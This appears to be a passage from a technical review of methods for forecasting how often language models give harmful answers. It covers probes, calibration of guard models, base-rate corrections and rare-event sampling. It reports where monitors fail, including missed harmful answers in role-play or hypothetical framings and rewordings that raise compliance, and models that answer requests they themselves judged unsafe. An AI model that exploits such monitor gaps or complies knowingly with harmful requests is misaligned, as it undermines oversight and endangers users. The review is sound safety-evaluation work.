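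ForeSight's mistakes suggest that it still relies partly on the request. It raised some false alarms when a sensitive request received a safe or evasive answer. It missed some harmful answers that were surrounded by warnings, and some that responded to requests framed as role-play or hypotheticals. Excluding answers on which the judges disagreed made the test easier. For Llama on one dataset, this removed 122 of 550 answers. ForeSight's scores tended to rise with the number of judges who called a disputed answer harmful, but the average rank correlation was only 0.34.

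### Asking the model about itself

A model may correctly classify a request as dangerous and still comply, which limits what a developer without a probe can learn by asking it. *R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied this in reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. These models told 50 harmful requests from 50 harmless ones about as well as ordinary chat models did. Yet on two larger sets of harmful requests, the 7-billion-parameter model complied with an average of 80% and the 8-billion-parameter model with 83%.

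Telling the models to decide, before responding, whether the request was harmful reduced these averages to 55% and 51%, so they still complied with about half of the harmful requests. *R1-ACT* interprets the reduction as the instruction activating safety knowledge that the models already had. But the instruction also hints that something may be wrong with the request, so it could make a model more cautious without improving its judgement.

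Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, asked a model whether each harmful request was unsafe, had the same model answer it normally, and then had the answer judged for harm. In about 5% of cases, the model classified the request as unsafe and still gave a harmful answer.

Given these results, forecasting query risk requires a question about the answers to a request, such as how many of 100 answers a judge would label harmful. "Is this request unsafe?" is only about the request, as is asking for a risk score between 0 and 1 if the score is defined as the probability that the message is unsafe. The question also has to be asked separately from the request. In *R1-ACT*'s experiment, raising the issue of harm within the request cut compliance by 26 to 32 percentage points, so a forecast obtained that way would change the behaviour it was meant to predict. The earlier study of self-predicted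 refusals avoided this problem by using a fresh conversation.

Prefix Probing itself gets a signal without asking the model anything. It compares how probable the model finds two sets of openings:

s = (average log-probability of refusing openings) − (average log-probability of agreeing openings)

A high s means the model leans towards refusal. The model generates no text, and reusing the computation from reading the request limits the extra time to 3–15 milliseconds. Across five datasets and eight models, the average F1 for detecting harmful requests ranged from 79 to 86, compared with 83 to 87 when the researchers asked each model directly.

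For some models, this method is really a trained classifier, although it looks like a forecast of refusal. Ordinary phrases such as "Sorry, I can't assist" worked badly on Qwen3-8B, where harmful requests tended to get lower scores than harmless ones. Yang and colleagues therefore searched for openings that separated 30 harmful requests from 30 harmless ones. For Qwen3-32B, the "agreeing" openings they found are word fragments that no normal answer would begin with. The probabilities of these fragments can help sort requests, but they don't estimate how often the model will agree to help.

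### Does the probe learn harm or wording?

Probes usually learn from harmful requests in one dataset and harmless requests in another. These datasets often differ in style as well as content, so a probe can score well by learning the style. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind ForeSight, tested this in *False Sense of Security* on models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

The probes were more than 98% accurate on new requests from the datasets used in training, but a basic classifier that counts words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate too. The probes detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two sets from outside those datasets.

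The researchers then replaced the harmful content with something innocent but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. When the researchers rephrased the same innocent content, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned how the requests in the harmful datasets were phrased. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless requests that contained alarming vocabulary.

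These accuracy figures somewhat overstate the problem because they depend on a fixed cutoff. If all scores are lower on a new dataset, accuracy can collapse even though harmful requests still rank above harmless ones. AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, doesn't depend on a cutoff. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which AUC fell by 8 to 16 points when the test datasets were absent from training, a serious loss but less severe than the accuracy figures suggest.

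David and Fomin tried to reduce it by adding a short instruction after the request that asks the model to classify the request. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system then discards the instruction so that it can't affect the answer. With each test dataset held out of training, AUC rose by an average of 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.6 on Qwen3.5-9B, where it was already high. Asking for a choice between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked nearly as well on Llama and Gemma as asking for "malicious" or "benign". The improvement is useful, but it doesn't show that the probe has learned what harm is.

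Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested whether activations hold information that the text alone does not. On their reworded requests, a linear probe at the user's last token, trained on 2,000 examples of each class, had an AUC of 0.81. A classifier trained on the same examples using a general-purpose numerical summary of the text had an AUC of 0.79, and one that counted words had 0.75. The probe was clearly better only on requests framed to persuade, where its AUC was 0.11 higher than the text-summary classifier's.

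There is less evidence on how well probes that predict whether the answer will be harmful work on datasets they weren't trained on. When ForeSight was trained on one dataset and tested on the other four, its average F1 on Llama-3.1-8B was between 42 and 59, depending on the training dataset, compared with 64 to 79 when training and test requests came from the same dataset. Random guessing would score about 49, and ForeSight did no better than that with two of the five training datasets.

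## Calibration: when a risk score is a probability

Most of the tests so far measured whether harmful cases score higher than harmless ones, or whether a yes-or-no verdict was right. But a developer who wants to refuse every request with more than a 5% chance of harm needs scores that are accurate probabilities. So does anyone who adds up the risks of individual queries to get the expected number of harmful answers in a day.

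A score is calibrated if it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs, so 30% of the requests that score 0.3 should lead to that outcome. Calibration is separate from ranking. If a developer divides every score by ten, the order of the requests stays the same, and so do AUC and AUPRC, but scores that were accurate are now ten times too low. If every request instead gets the base rate as its score, the scores are perfectly calibrated but can't be used to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones.

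A risk score also has to be calibrated against the right outcome. Only about 7% of the requests labelled malicious in Mishra and colleagues' corpus got a harmful answer, so a score of 0.9 that was well calibrated for malice would be far too high as an estimate of query risk.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a classifier gives 100 requests one of three scores, and the model then answers each request once.

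| Score | Requests | Harmful answers | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups cases with similar scores into bins and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) · |average score in bin − share harmful in bin|

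Here it is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.13, so the scores are off by 13 percentage points on average. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score p and its outcome y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

Brier = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score for the table is 0.185. Lower is better for both measures. Replacing the scores of 0.6 with 0.3 and those of 0.9 with 0.7 would reduce the ECE to 0 and the Brier score to 0.150. Giving all 100 requests the base rate of 0.28 would also produce an ECE of 0, but a Brier score of 0.202. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also measures how well a forecaster distinguishes riskier requests from safer ones.

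Even a perfect forecast rarely gets a Brier score of 0, because each answer is a random draw. If a request has a query risk of 30%, the correct forecast of 0.3 gets an average Brier score of 0.21 when it is scored against single answers.

Many studies of guard models compute ECE on the guard's confidence in its verdict. A harm score of 0.2 becomes a "safe" verdict with 80% confidence, which is calibrated if such verdicts are right 80% of the time. This method can hide errors that matter for forecasting. For example, if a guard gives equal numbers of "harmful" and "safe" verdicts, all with 90% confidence, and is right on 80% of the "harmful" ones and all of the "safe" ones, its overall accuracy is 90% and its ECE is 0. But its harm scores, 0.9 and 0.1, are both 10 percentage points too high.

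### Temperature scaling

A classifier is overconfident if its scores are too close to 0 or 1. The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which pulls all the scores towards 0.5. It converts a score to odds, p/(1 − p), raises the odds to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and converts the result back to a score. With T = 2, odds of 99 to 1 (a score of 0.99) become about 10 to 1 (0.91). With T = 5, they become about 2.5 to 1 (0.71). Sampling temperature uses the same arithmetic, but over a whole vocabulary instead of two possible verdicts.

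To choose T, a developer takes labelled examples that the classifier wasn't trained on and finds the value that gives the lowest log loss. Log loss is the average of −log(probability given to what happened), and it penalises confident mistakes heavily. A harmful case that scored 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, while one that scored 0.001 has a loss of 6.9.

Temperature scaling leaves the order of the scores unchanged and keeps 0.5 at 0.5, so it cannot improve ranking or change any verdict that depends on a cutoff of 0.5. It also can't correct scores that are consistently too high. If only 10% of requests that score 0.5 turn out to be harmful, no value of T will correct that score.

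### How well guard models do

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, which covered nine guard models and twelve benchmarks. These models output a verdict as a word, so the researchers took the probability of each possible verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", and rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1.

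Average ECE on requests, which six of the guards can assess, ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On answers, which all nine can assess, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%. The guards were mostly overconfident. On one test set, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence.

The averages combine datasets with very different calibration errors. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on the harmful requests in HarmBench. A model that classifies well can still be poorly calibrated. On requests that contained jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

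Liu and colleagues also found that a guard's score for an answer depends partly on the request. When they replaced answers with a single space, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63% after safe requests and 16% after unsafe ones.

They then tried three corrections that need no retraining:

- Temperature scaling, with T fitted on one dataset and applied to the others, reduced ECE on answers for eight of the nine guards. For the best-calibrated one, MD-Judge, it raised ECE from 11.4% to 14.5%.
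- Contextual calibration measures which way a guard leans on an empty input and divides that bias out. It reduced ECE on requests for five of six guards, by three points at most, but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%.
- Batch calibration estimates the bias from the average score over a batch of real inputs. On requests it usually did worse than contextual calibration.

No guard's average ECE fell below 11% with any of them.

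Temperature scaling did much better in *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), a study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The study tested six general-purpose language models and four guards on about 1,400 items from seven datasets. Half of the items were harmful. The general-purpose models had an average confidence of 94% but an accuracy of 74%. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Mistral-7B's ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.035.

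The difference between the two studies probably comes from the data used to fit the temperature, T. Hu fitted T on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so both halves had the same mix of content. Liu and colleagues reused one temperature on unfamiliar datasets. A developer whose users change their habits, or who faces a new kind of attack, is closer to the situation Liu and colleagues tested.

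Hu's results also show that average ECE is a poor guide to the kind of mistake a model makes. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, at 0.127, but its ECE on harmful items alone was 0.310.

Confidence can be used to decide which cases to send to a person. When Hu handed over the least confident half, the average error rate on the rest fell from 26% to 15%. For Gemma-2-9B it fell from 17% to 8%, but for OLMo-2-7B only from 32% to 25%, because many of its mistakes were confident. Temperature scaling makes no difference here, since it doesn't change which items are least confident.

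The dedicated guards had a lower average ECE than the general-purpose models (0.13 against 0.205, excluding datasets that overlapped with a guard's training data) and raised fewer false alarms. But among these guards, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

Newer guards show some progress. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built one that predicts a verdict indirectly. It hides parts of a text and measures how well it can fill them in, first assuming the text is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. Its average ECE was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, although Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking (an average AUPRC of 0.941 against 0.927).

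*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3% for a guard that judges answers in a single pass, and 1.5% after temperature scaling. A competing guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. Presumably the reasoning has already determined the verdict by the time the guard gives it, so the verdict's probability no longer reflects any doubt. Running the guard again would recover little of that doubt, since fresh reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text.

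Liu and colleagues left calibration during training for later, but other researchers have worked on it. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to respond consistently to paraphrases and found that their calibration also improved. *UniGuard* (2026) collects several versions of the same case and moves the guard's confidence in each version towards the average probability that the guard gives the correct label on the other versions.

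### ProbGuard: training on sampled outcomes

All of these guards learn from labels on a text that already exists. *ProbGuard* instead learns from the unsafe share among sampled continuations, in five steps:

1. A target model receives a harmful request and writes the first 5 to 15 tokens of an answer.
2. From that point, the researchers sample 16 separate continuations at temperature 1, each up to 512 tokens long.
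3. A specially trained judge called CalibEval labels each completed answer. If four of the 16 are unsafe, the number to predict is 0.25.
4. For each token already written, the researchers record the model's 50 most probable choices and their probabilities. They convert this record into a form that works for any target model, since different models divide text into different tokens.
5. ProbGuard, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, learns to predict the unsafe share from the request and the record.

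The researchers compared ProbGuard with 13 alternatives on three target models and three datasets, ten tokens into the answer. ProbGuard had the best Brier score in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with scores from 0.004 to 0.069, and the best ECE in eight. The exception was Llama 3 on the SEval dataset, where a probe called ShieldHead had an ECE of 0.094 and ProbGuard had 0.099. On average, ProbGuard's Brier score was 80% lower than the best alternative's, and its ECE was 72% lower.

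These Brier scores compare each forecast with the share of 16 answers that were harmful, which varies much less than a single outcome. That makes the scores far lower than the 0.21 that a perfect forecast of a 30% risk gets against single outcomes. Against the share of 16 answers, the same forecast would score 0.21/16, or about 0.013.

Much of the improvement probably comes from what ProbGuard was trained to predict. Many of the alternatives were guards built to classify text as safe or unsafe, but the test required them to estimate something else. A version of ProbGuard that learned the same unsafe shares from tokens, without the record of probabilities, did almost as well. For Qwen3-8B on the PKU dataset, its Brier score was 0.016, compared with 0.014 for the standard version, and its ECE was lower (0.018 against 0.025).

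The researchers tested ProbGuard 5 to 20 tokens into the answer, when many answers have already started to refuse or comply, so it is a boundary case like ForeSight. The Brier score improved only slightly over that range, from 0.0174 to 0.0157. They did not test it at zero tokens, but the same procedure would work there, using the model's first-token probabilities as the record.

Sixteen samples also give a coarse target, because the smallest share above zero is one in 16, about 6%. A request with a query risk of one in 1,000 produces 16 harmless answers 98.4% of the time, so its target is almost always 0, the same as for a request with no risk. Even at a risk of 1%, the target is 0 in 85% of cases. A classifier can learn values between 0 and 6% by averaging over many similar requests, but the test can't confirm them for any one request because its targets also come from 16 samples.

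The judge's errors also limit how small a risk can be measured. CalibEval wrongly flagged 5.8% of the answers labelled safe in its test dataset. As with Mishra and colleagues' judge, the rate is probably lower when most answers are plain refusals, but it would have to fall by a factor of more than 50 before a risk of one in 1,000 stood out from the false flags.

### Correcting for the base rate

A score that is calibrated on one population can be badly wrong on another where harm is rarer. Benchmarks often contain about as many harmful items as harmless ones, while in everyday traffic perhaps one request in 1,000 leads to harm. Bayes' rule gives the correction, and it is simplest in odds:

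odds of harm given the score = likelihood ratio × odds of harm before the score

A score's likelihood ratio is the rate at which harmful cases get that score divided by the rate at which harmless cases do. If half the cases are harmful, the odds of harm before seeing the score are 1 to 1. A calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds after seeing it are 9 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9.

Now suppose that one case in 1,000 is harmful. The odds before the score are 1 to 999, and the odds after it are 9 to 999. As a probability, that is 9/1,008, or about 0.009. For a score s, an old base rate π and a new one π′, the general formula is:

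new odds = s/(1 − s) × [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)]

The next table applies it to four scores that are calibrated where half the cases are harmful.

| Score where 50% are harmful | Where 10% are | Where 1% are | Where 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The last column shows why small errors near 1 matter. On a balanced benchmark, scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than almost every ECE reported above. Where one case in 1,000 is harmful, the same two scores correspond to probabilities of 9% and 50%.

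Lek and colleagues' guard estimates the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. To turn this into a probability, they say they assume that safe and unsafe text are equally common. If only one text in 1,000 is unsafe, a developer would subtract 6.9, the natural logarithm of 999, from the guard's estimate before converting it. This base-rate correction shifts the log-odds, while temperature scaling divides them by a constant, so an overconfident guard may need both.

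The base rate can even change which classifier is best. In Hu's calculations, if only 1% of content is harmful, OLMo-2-7B is the best of the general-purpose models even when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. It misses 54% of harmful items but ranks first because it flags so few harmless ones.

The correction is accurate only if harmful and harmless cases resemble those in the benchmark and only their proportions differ, which is often untrue. Everyday harmless requests sound less alarming than those in benchmarks such as XSTest, so a smaller share of them would score 0.9. The likelihood ratio would then be higher than 9, and the corrected figure of 0.009 would be too low. Attackers who word their requests carefully have the opposite effect, because a smaller share of harmful requests gets high scores. A developer can check the correction by labelling a random sample of live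 cases that scored about 0.9. If it is right, roughly nine in 1,000 will be harmful.

### From refusal rates to exposure

The same problem affects published safety results for whole models. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on the share of tests a model passes or fails. They object to calling such shares probabilities of unsafe behaviour, because a benchmark's mix of requests need not resemble what users send. They propose a simple adjustment for each category of harm:

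calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in the category

As an illustration, they combined refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 with category shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions with a chatbot. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, the formula gives these results:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Estimated harmful answers per million requests |
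|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text swaps the refusal rates and results for violence and sexual content. The model refused requests in these two categories about equally often, but the estimate for sexual content is almost ten times higher because users ask for it much more often.

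The estimates are rough. The formula counts every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, which overstates the risk. It also assumes that the model refuses WildChat requests as often as benchmark requests in the same category, but real requests may be milder or more ambiguous. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is not a representative sample, and they aim only to show that prevalence can change the estimates by orders of magnitude.

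A developer can't use a category's figure to tell which of two requests within it is riskier. But the figure could serve as the base rate for correcting a guard's scores, if someone first checks how many of the answers are really harmful. Frequency also doesn't measure severity. Yu and colleagues point out that twice as many failures on extremism could cause far more than twice the harm.

### Scores near one in a million

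ECE is a poor guide to very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a million requests a query risk of one in a million, when the true figure is one in 1,000. The developer expects one harmful answer and gets about 1,000. Yet each score is off by only 0.000999, so the ECE is just under 0.001, which is lower than that of any guard model above, including ProbGuard at its best (0.007). The Brier score is even less sensitive. It squares the error, so the mistake adds only about one millionth to it.

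Wide bins make this worse. ProbGuard's ECE uses ten equal-width bins, which puts a score of 0.000001 in the same bin as a score of 0.09. ECE compares only the averages within each bin, so scores that are too high for some requests can cancel out scores that are too low for others.

Log loss does respond to this kind of error. In the example, the wrong forecast has an expected log loss of 0.0138 per request, compared with 0.0079 for the correct one. But if the test contains no harmful answers, the wrong forecast gets the better score. With a true risk of one in 1,000, a test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none.

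Checking a very low risk directly takes a very large number of samples. If an evaluator sees no harmful answers in n trials, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a risk of less than one in a million would take about three million answers, none of them harmful, whereas Hu's whole benchmark has about 1,400 items. Researchers therefore use special methods to estimate rare events. Even a judge that wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise 300 false alarms in a test of three million.

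## Rare harmful answers to a single request

The most direct way to measure the query risk of one request is to send it to the model many times and count the harmful answers. The 3/n bound applies when none of the n answers is harmful. If the true risk is p, the chance of getting no harmful answers is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3.

Measuring a small risk takes far more answers than bounding it. If each of n answers has a small probability p of being harmful, the number of harmful answers averages np and has a standard deviation of about √(np), so the typical relative error is 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 harmful answers, or about 100/p answers in total. For a risk of one in 10,000, that is a million answers, which would cost $12,500 at Claude Opus 5's list price if each were 500 tokens long. For a risk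 of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives a figure of about 100 billion answers.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell and colleagues used plain sampling to show how much harmful behavior checking only one answer can miss. They took 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Five safety-trained open-weight models each answered every request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1.

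| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Sampling more answers per request raised the number of requests with a harmful answer from 5 to about 232 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also changed the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 answers per request.

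The last column counts a request if even one answer in 10,000 was harmful, so it is not the share of answers that were harmful. Most of these requests have only a small chance of getting a harmful answer. When Llama-3.1-8B answered a subset of 100 requests 100 times each, only 11 of the requests got any harmful answers.

Even 10,000 answers give only a rough estimate of a small risk. If 10 of them are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

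### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws answers from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the difference. Let p(x | c) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x | c) the probability that the second model does. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the query risk unchanged:

Q(c) = Σ p(x | c) · h(x; c) = Σ q(x | c) · [p(x | c) / q(x | c)] · h(x; c)

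The last sum is an average over answers from the second model. An evaluator can therefore draw n answers from it, have the judge label them, and compute

estimate = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · h(xᵢ; c), where w(x) = p(x | c) / q(x | c)

Each harmful answer counts in proportion to its weight w, which is small if the second model gives that answer much more often than the original does. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to exactly Q(c) over many repetitions, as long as the second model gives some probability to every harmful answer the original could produce. Computing the weights requires both models' token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get.

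Unbiased estimates can still be useless. Suppose a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives one of two harmful answers, A or B, so the query risk is 0.001. An evaluator can sample from either of two less safe variants of the model. Both give a harmful answer half the time, but Variant 1 keeps the original ratio of A to B, while Variant 2's harmful answers are almost all A.

| Answer | Original | Variant 1 | Weight | Variant 2 | Weight |
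|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.999 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.49999 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.0009 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 90 |

With Variant 1, every harmful answer has a weight of 0.002. If 500 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the estimate is 500 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.001, which is correct. About 100 answers are enough for a 10% error, compared with 100,000 for plain sampling.

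With Variant 2, 99% of runs of 1,000 answers contain no B and give an estimate of about 0.0001, which is ten times too low. In most of the other runs, a single B adds 90/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 90 times too high. The average over all runs is still 0.001, but reducing the error to 10% would take about eight million answers, 80 times as many as plain sampling. Almost all runs give about the same estimate, so an evaluator who repeated the experiment a few times would probably see no sign of a problem.

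The variance formula in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* separates the two sources of error:

(relative error)² = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the variant's answers that are harmful, and D measures how much the variant's mix of harmful answers differs from the original's. (D is the chi-squared divergence, which is the sum of a²/b over all harmful answers, minus 1, where a is an answer's share of the original's harmful answers and b is its share of the variant's.) Both variants have an r of 0.5. D is 0 for Variant 1 and about 40,500 for Variant 2. Plain sampling also has a D of 0, but its r is the query risk.

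Long answers make a large D more likely because the weight of an answer is a product with one factor for each token. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens 1.05 times the probability that the variant does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

Very high estimates also deserve more trust than very low ones. An unbiased estimate that is never negative can exceed ten times the true value at most 10% of the time, since otherwise its average would exceed the true value. There is no similar limit on how often it falls far below the true value. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that the judge would flag many answers, while a very low one may only mean that the sample missed the main kind of harmful answer.

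### Tests of importance sampling

Angell and colleagues sample from a less safe variant of the model under test. They use 10% of the requests to find the variant that should give the smallest error, then use it for every request. More extreme variants gave harmful answers more often but matched the original model less well, which is the trade-off between r and D.

With 1,000 answers per request, most of the method's estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate risks near one in 10,000. But the plain-sampling estimates used for comparison are rough at that level, because 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average.

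The method also worked for two kinds of bad answer to ordinary questions: invented facts, and flattery that puts agreement before accuracy. Angell and colleagues tested two models on 20 leading questions for each kind. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with flattery, which was rarer.

These results don't test the smallest estimates, because the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². Ten thousand harmless answers would show only that the risk is below 3 in 10,000, which is 60 million times the estimate. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was exactly 0, which can't be right for a model that can produce any sequence of tokens.

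Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, got less favourable results when they independently reran the method on Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of harm. Averaged over five runs of 1,024 samples, the estimates were off by 31% for disinformation, 44% for hate and 129% for illegal goods. The true risks, according to 10,000 plain samples, were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%.

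At those risks, plain sampling with the same number of answers would typically be off by only about 9%, 7% and 28%. However, the rerun's variant gave harmful answers about as often as the original on disinformation, and only half as often on hate. A variant that isn't less safe can't reduce the number of samples needed, so the rerun is weak evidence against a well-tuned version of the method, but it does show that the method can fail when someone else sets it up.

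*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tests importance sampling on much rarer events whose probability can be calculated in another way, such as a particular token appearing among the next 50 tokens. The researchers prepared a separate sampling model for each event. After that, 128 samples were enough to estimate probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion on GPT-2 Small to within a factor of about 15 in 95% of runs, averaged across events.

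The saving was smaller when an event could happen in more ways. It was 2,090-fold for three words in a fixed order but only 196-fold for three words in any order. Harmful answers can take far more forms than either. Preparing the sampling model also takes computation. For the most common fixed-order event, with a probability of 0.26%, the whole procedure took about 60 times as much computation as plain sampling. Angell and colleagues used one variant for all requests, which spread the computation needed for preparation across them.

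Which of these methods performs best also depends on how their errors are scored. With squared relative error, an estimate of 0 has a penalty of 1, while an estimate ten times too high has a penalty of 81. A method that always answered 0 could therefore beat one that sometimes overestimated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a score with an adjustable penalty for underestimates. In its tests on single tokens, the best method changed with the penalty, because a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized more. Favoring overestimates makes sense for catastrophic harm, but a system that used the estimates to decide which requests to decline would wrongly refuse more of them.

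### Other wordings and other requests

A developer who stores an estimate for one request needs it to hold for similar ones. To test this, Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 requests, then estimated the risk of every paraphrase. They found that innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, as in these two examples:

| Subject of the request | Model | Estimated risk, original wording | Estimated risk, riskiest paraphrase |
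|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0015 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0014 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |

Picking the highest of 25 estimates favours those that are too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore checked 100 requests with plain sampling, drawing 100 answers to each request's original wording and 100 to its riskiest paraphrase. With the paraphrase, the share of requests that got a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

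Chance therefore can't explain the effect, though some paraphrases changed the meaning of the request as well as its wording. One original asked how to beat up a neighbour without getting caught, while its paraphrase asked only how to confront the neighbour physically and avoid detection. A model might reasonably answer the paraphrase more often.

An accurate estimate for one wording can be a bad forecast for the next user, who may word the same request differently. The average risk across wordings is more useful, and it depends mostly on the riskiest wordings. If one wording in 25 has a risk of 19% and the rest have almost none, a user who picks a wording at random faces a risk of about 0.8%.

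Estimates for many requests can also support a forecast for requests that nobody has tested. Let F(τ) be the share of tested requests with a query risk of at most τ. If n new requests come from the same source, the chance that at least one of them has a risk above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of tested requests have a risk above 10%, the chance that 100 new requests include at least one such request is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Angell and colleagues pooled their 7,725 paraphrases, used a random 30% to estimate F, and accurately predicted how often high-risk requests would appear in the other 70%.

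This test was easy because the random split put paraphrases of almost every original request in both groups, so the "new" requests were reworded versions of tested ones. Real users may ask about entirely different things. The formula also can't estimate risks higher than any in the tested set, so forecasters use extreme value theory for those.

### Extrapolating from less safe models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe variant, but without importance weights. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, mixes the original model and the variant in different proportions. For every possible next token, it adds α times the original model's score to 1 − α times the variant's score, so α = 1 gives the original model.

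1. Starting near the original, draw 10 answers from each mixture, making the mixtures less and less safe until at least half the answers are harmful.
2. Go back towards the original, drawing up to 100 answers from each mixture and recording the harmful share, until a mixture gives no harmful answers.
3. Take the logarithm of each share below 50% and fit a straight line against α.
4. Extend the line to α = 1 and read off the estimate for the original model.

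Suppose mixtures with α at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give 10, 3 and 1 harmful answers out of 100 each. The fitted risk falls by a factor of about 3.2 for each step of 0.1 in α, reaching about 3 in 10,000 at α = 1. If the last mixture had given two harmful answers instead of one, the estimate would have been about 16 in 10,000, or five times higher. The estimate is this sensitive because the line extends well beyond the data.

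Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on Qwen3-4B with harmful requests from HarmBench. They kept the requests that produced no compliant answer in 100 samples, then divided them by whether at least one compliant answer appeared in 100,000. Their method matched plain sampling's AUC in separating the two groups, with up to 30 times fewer samples.

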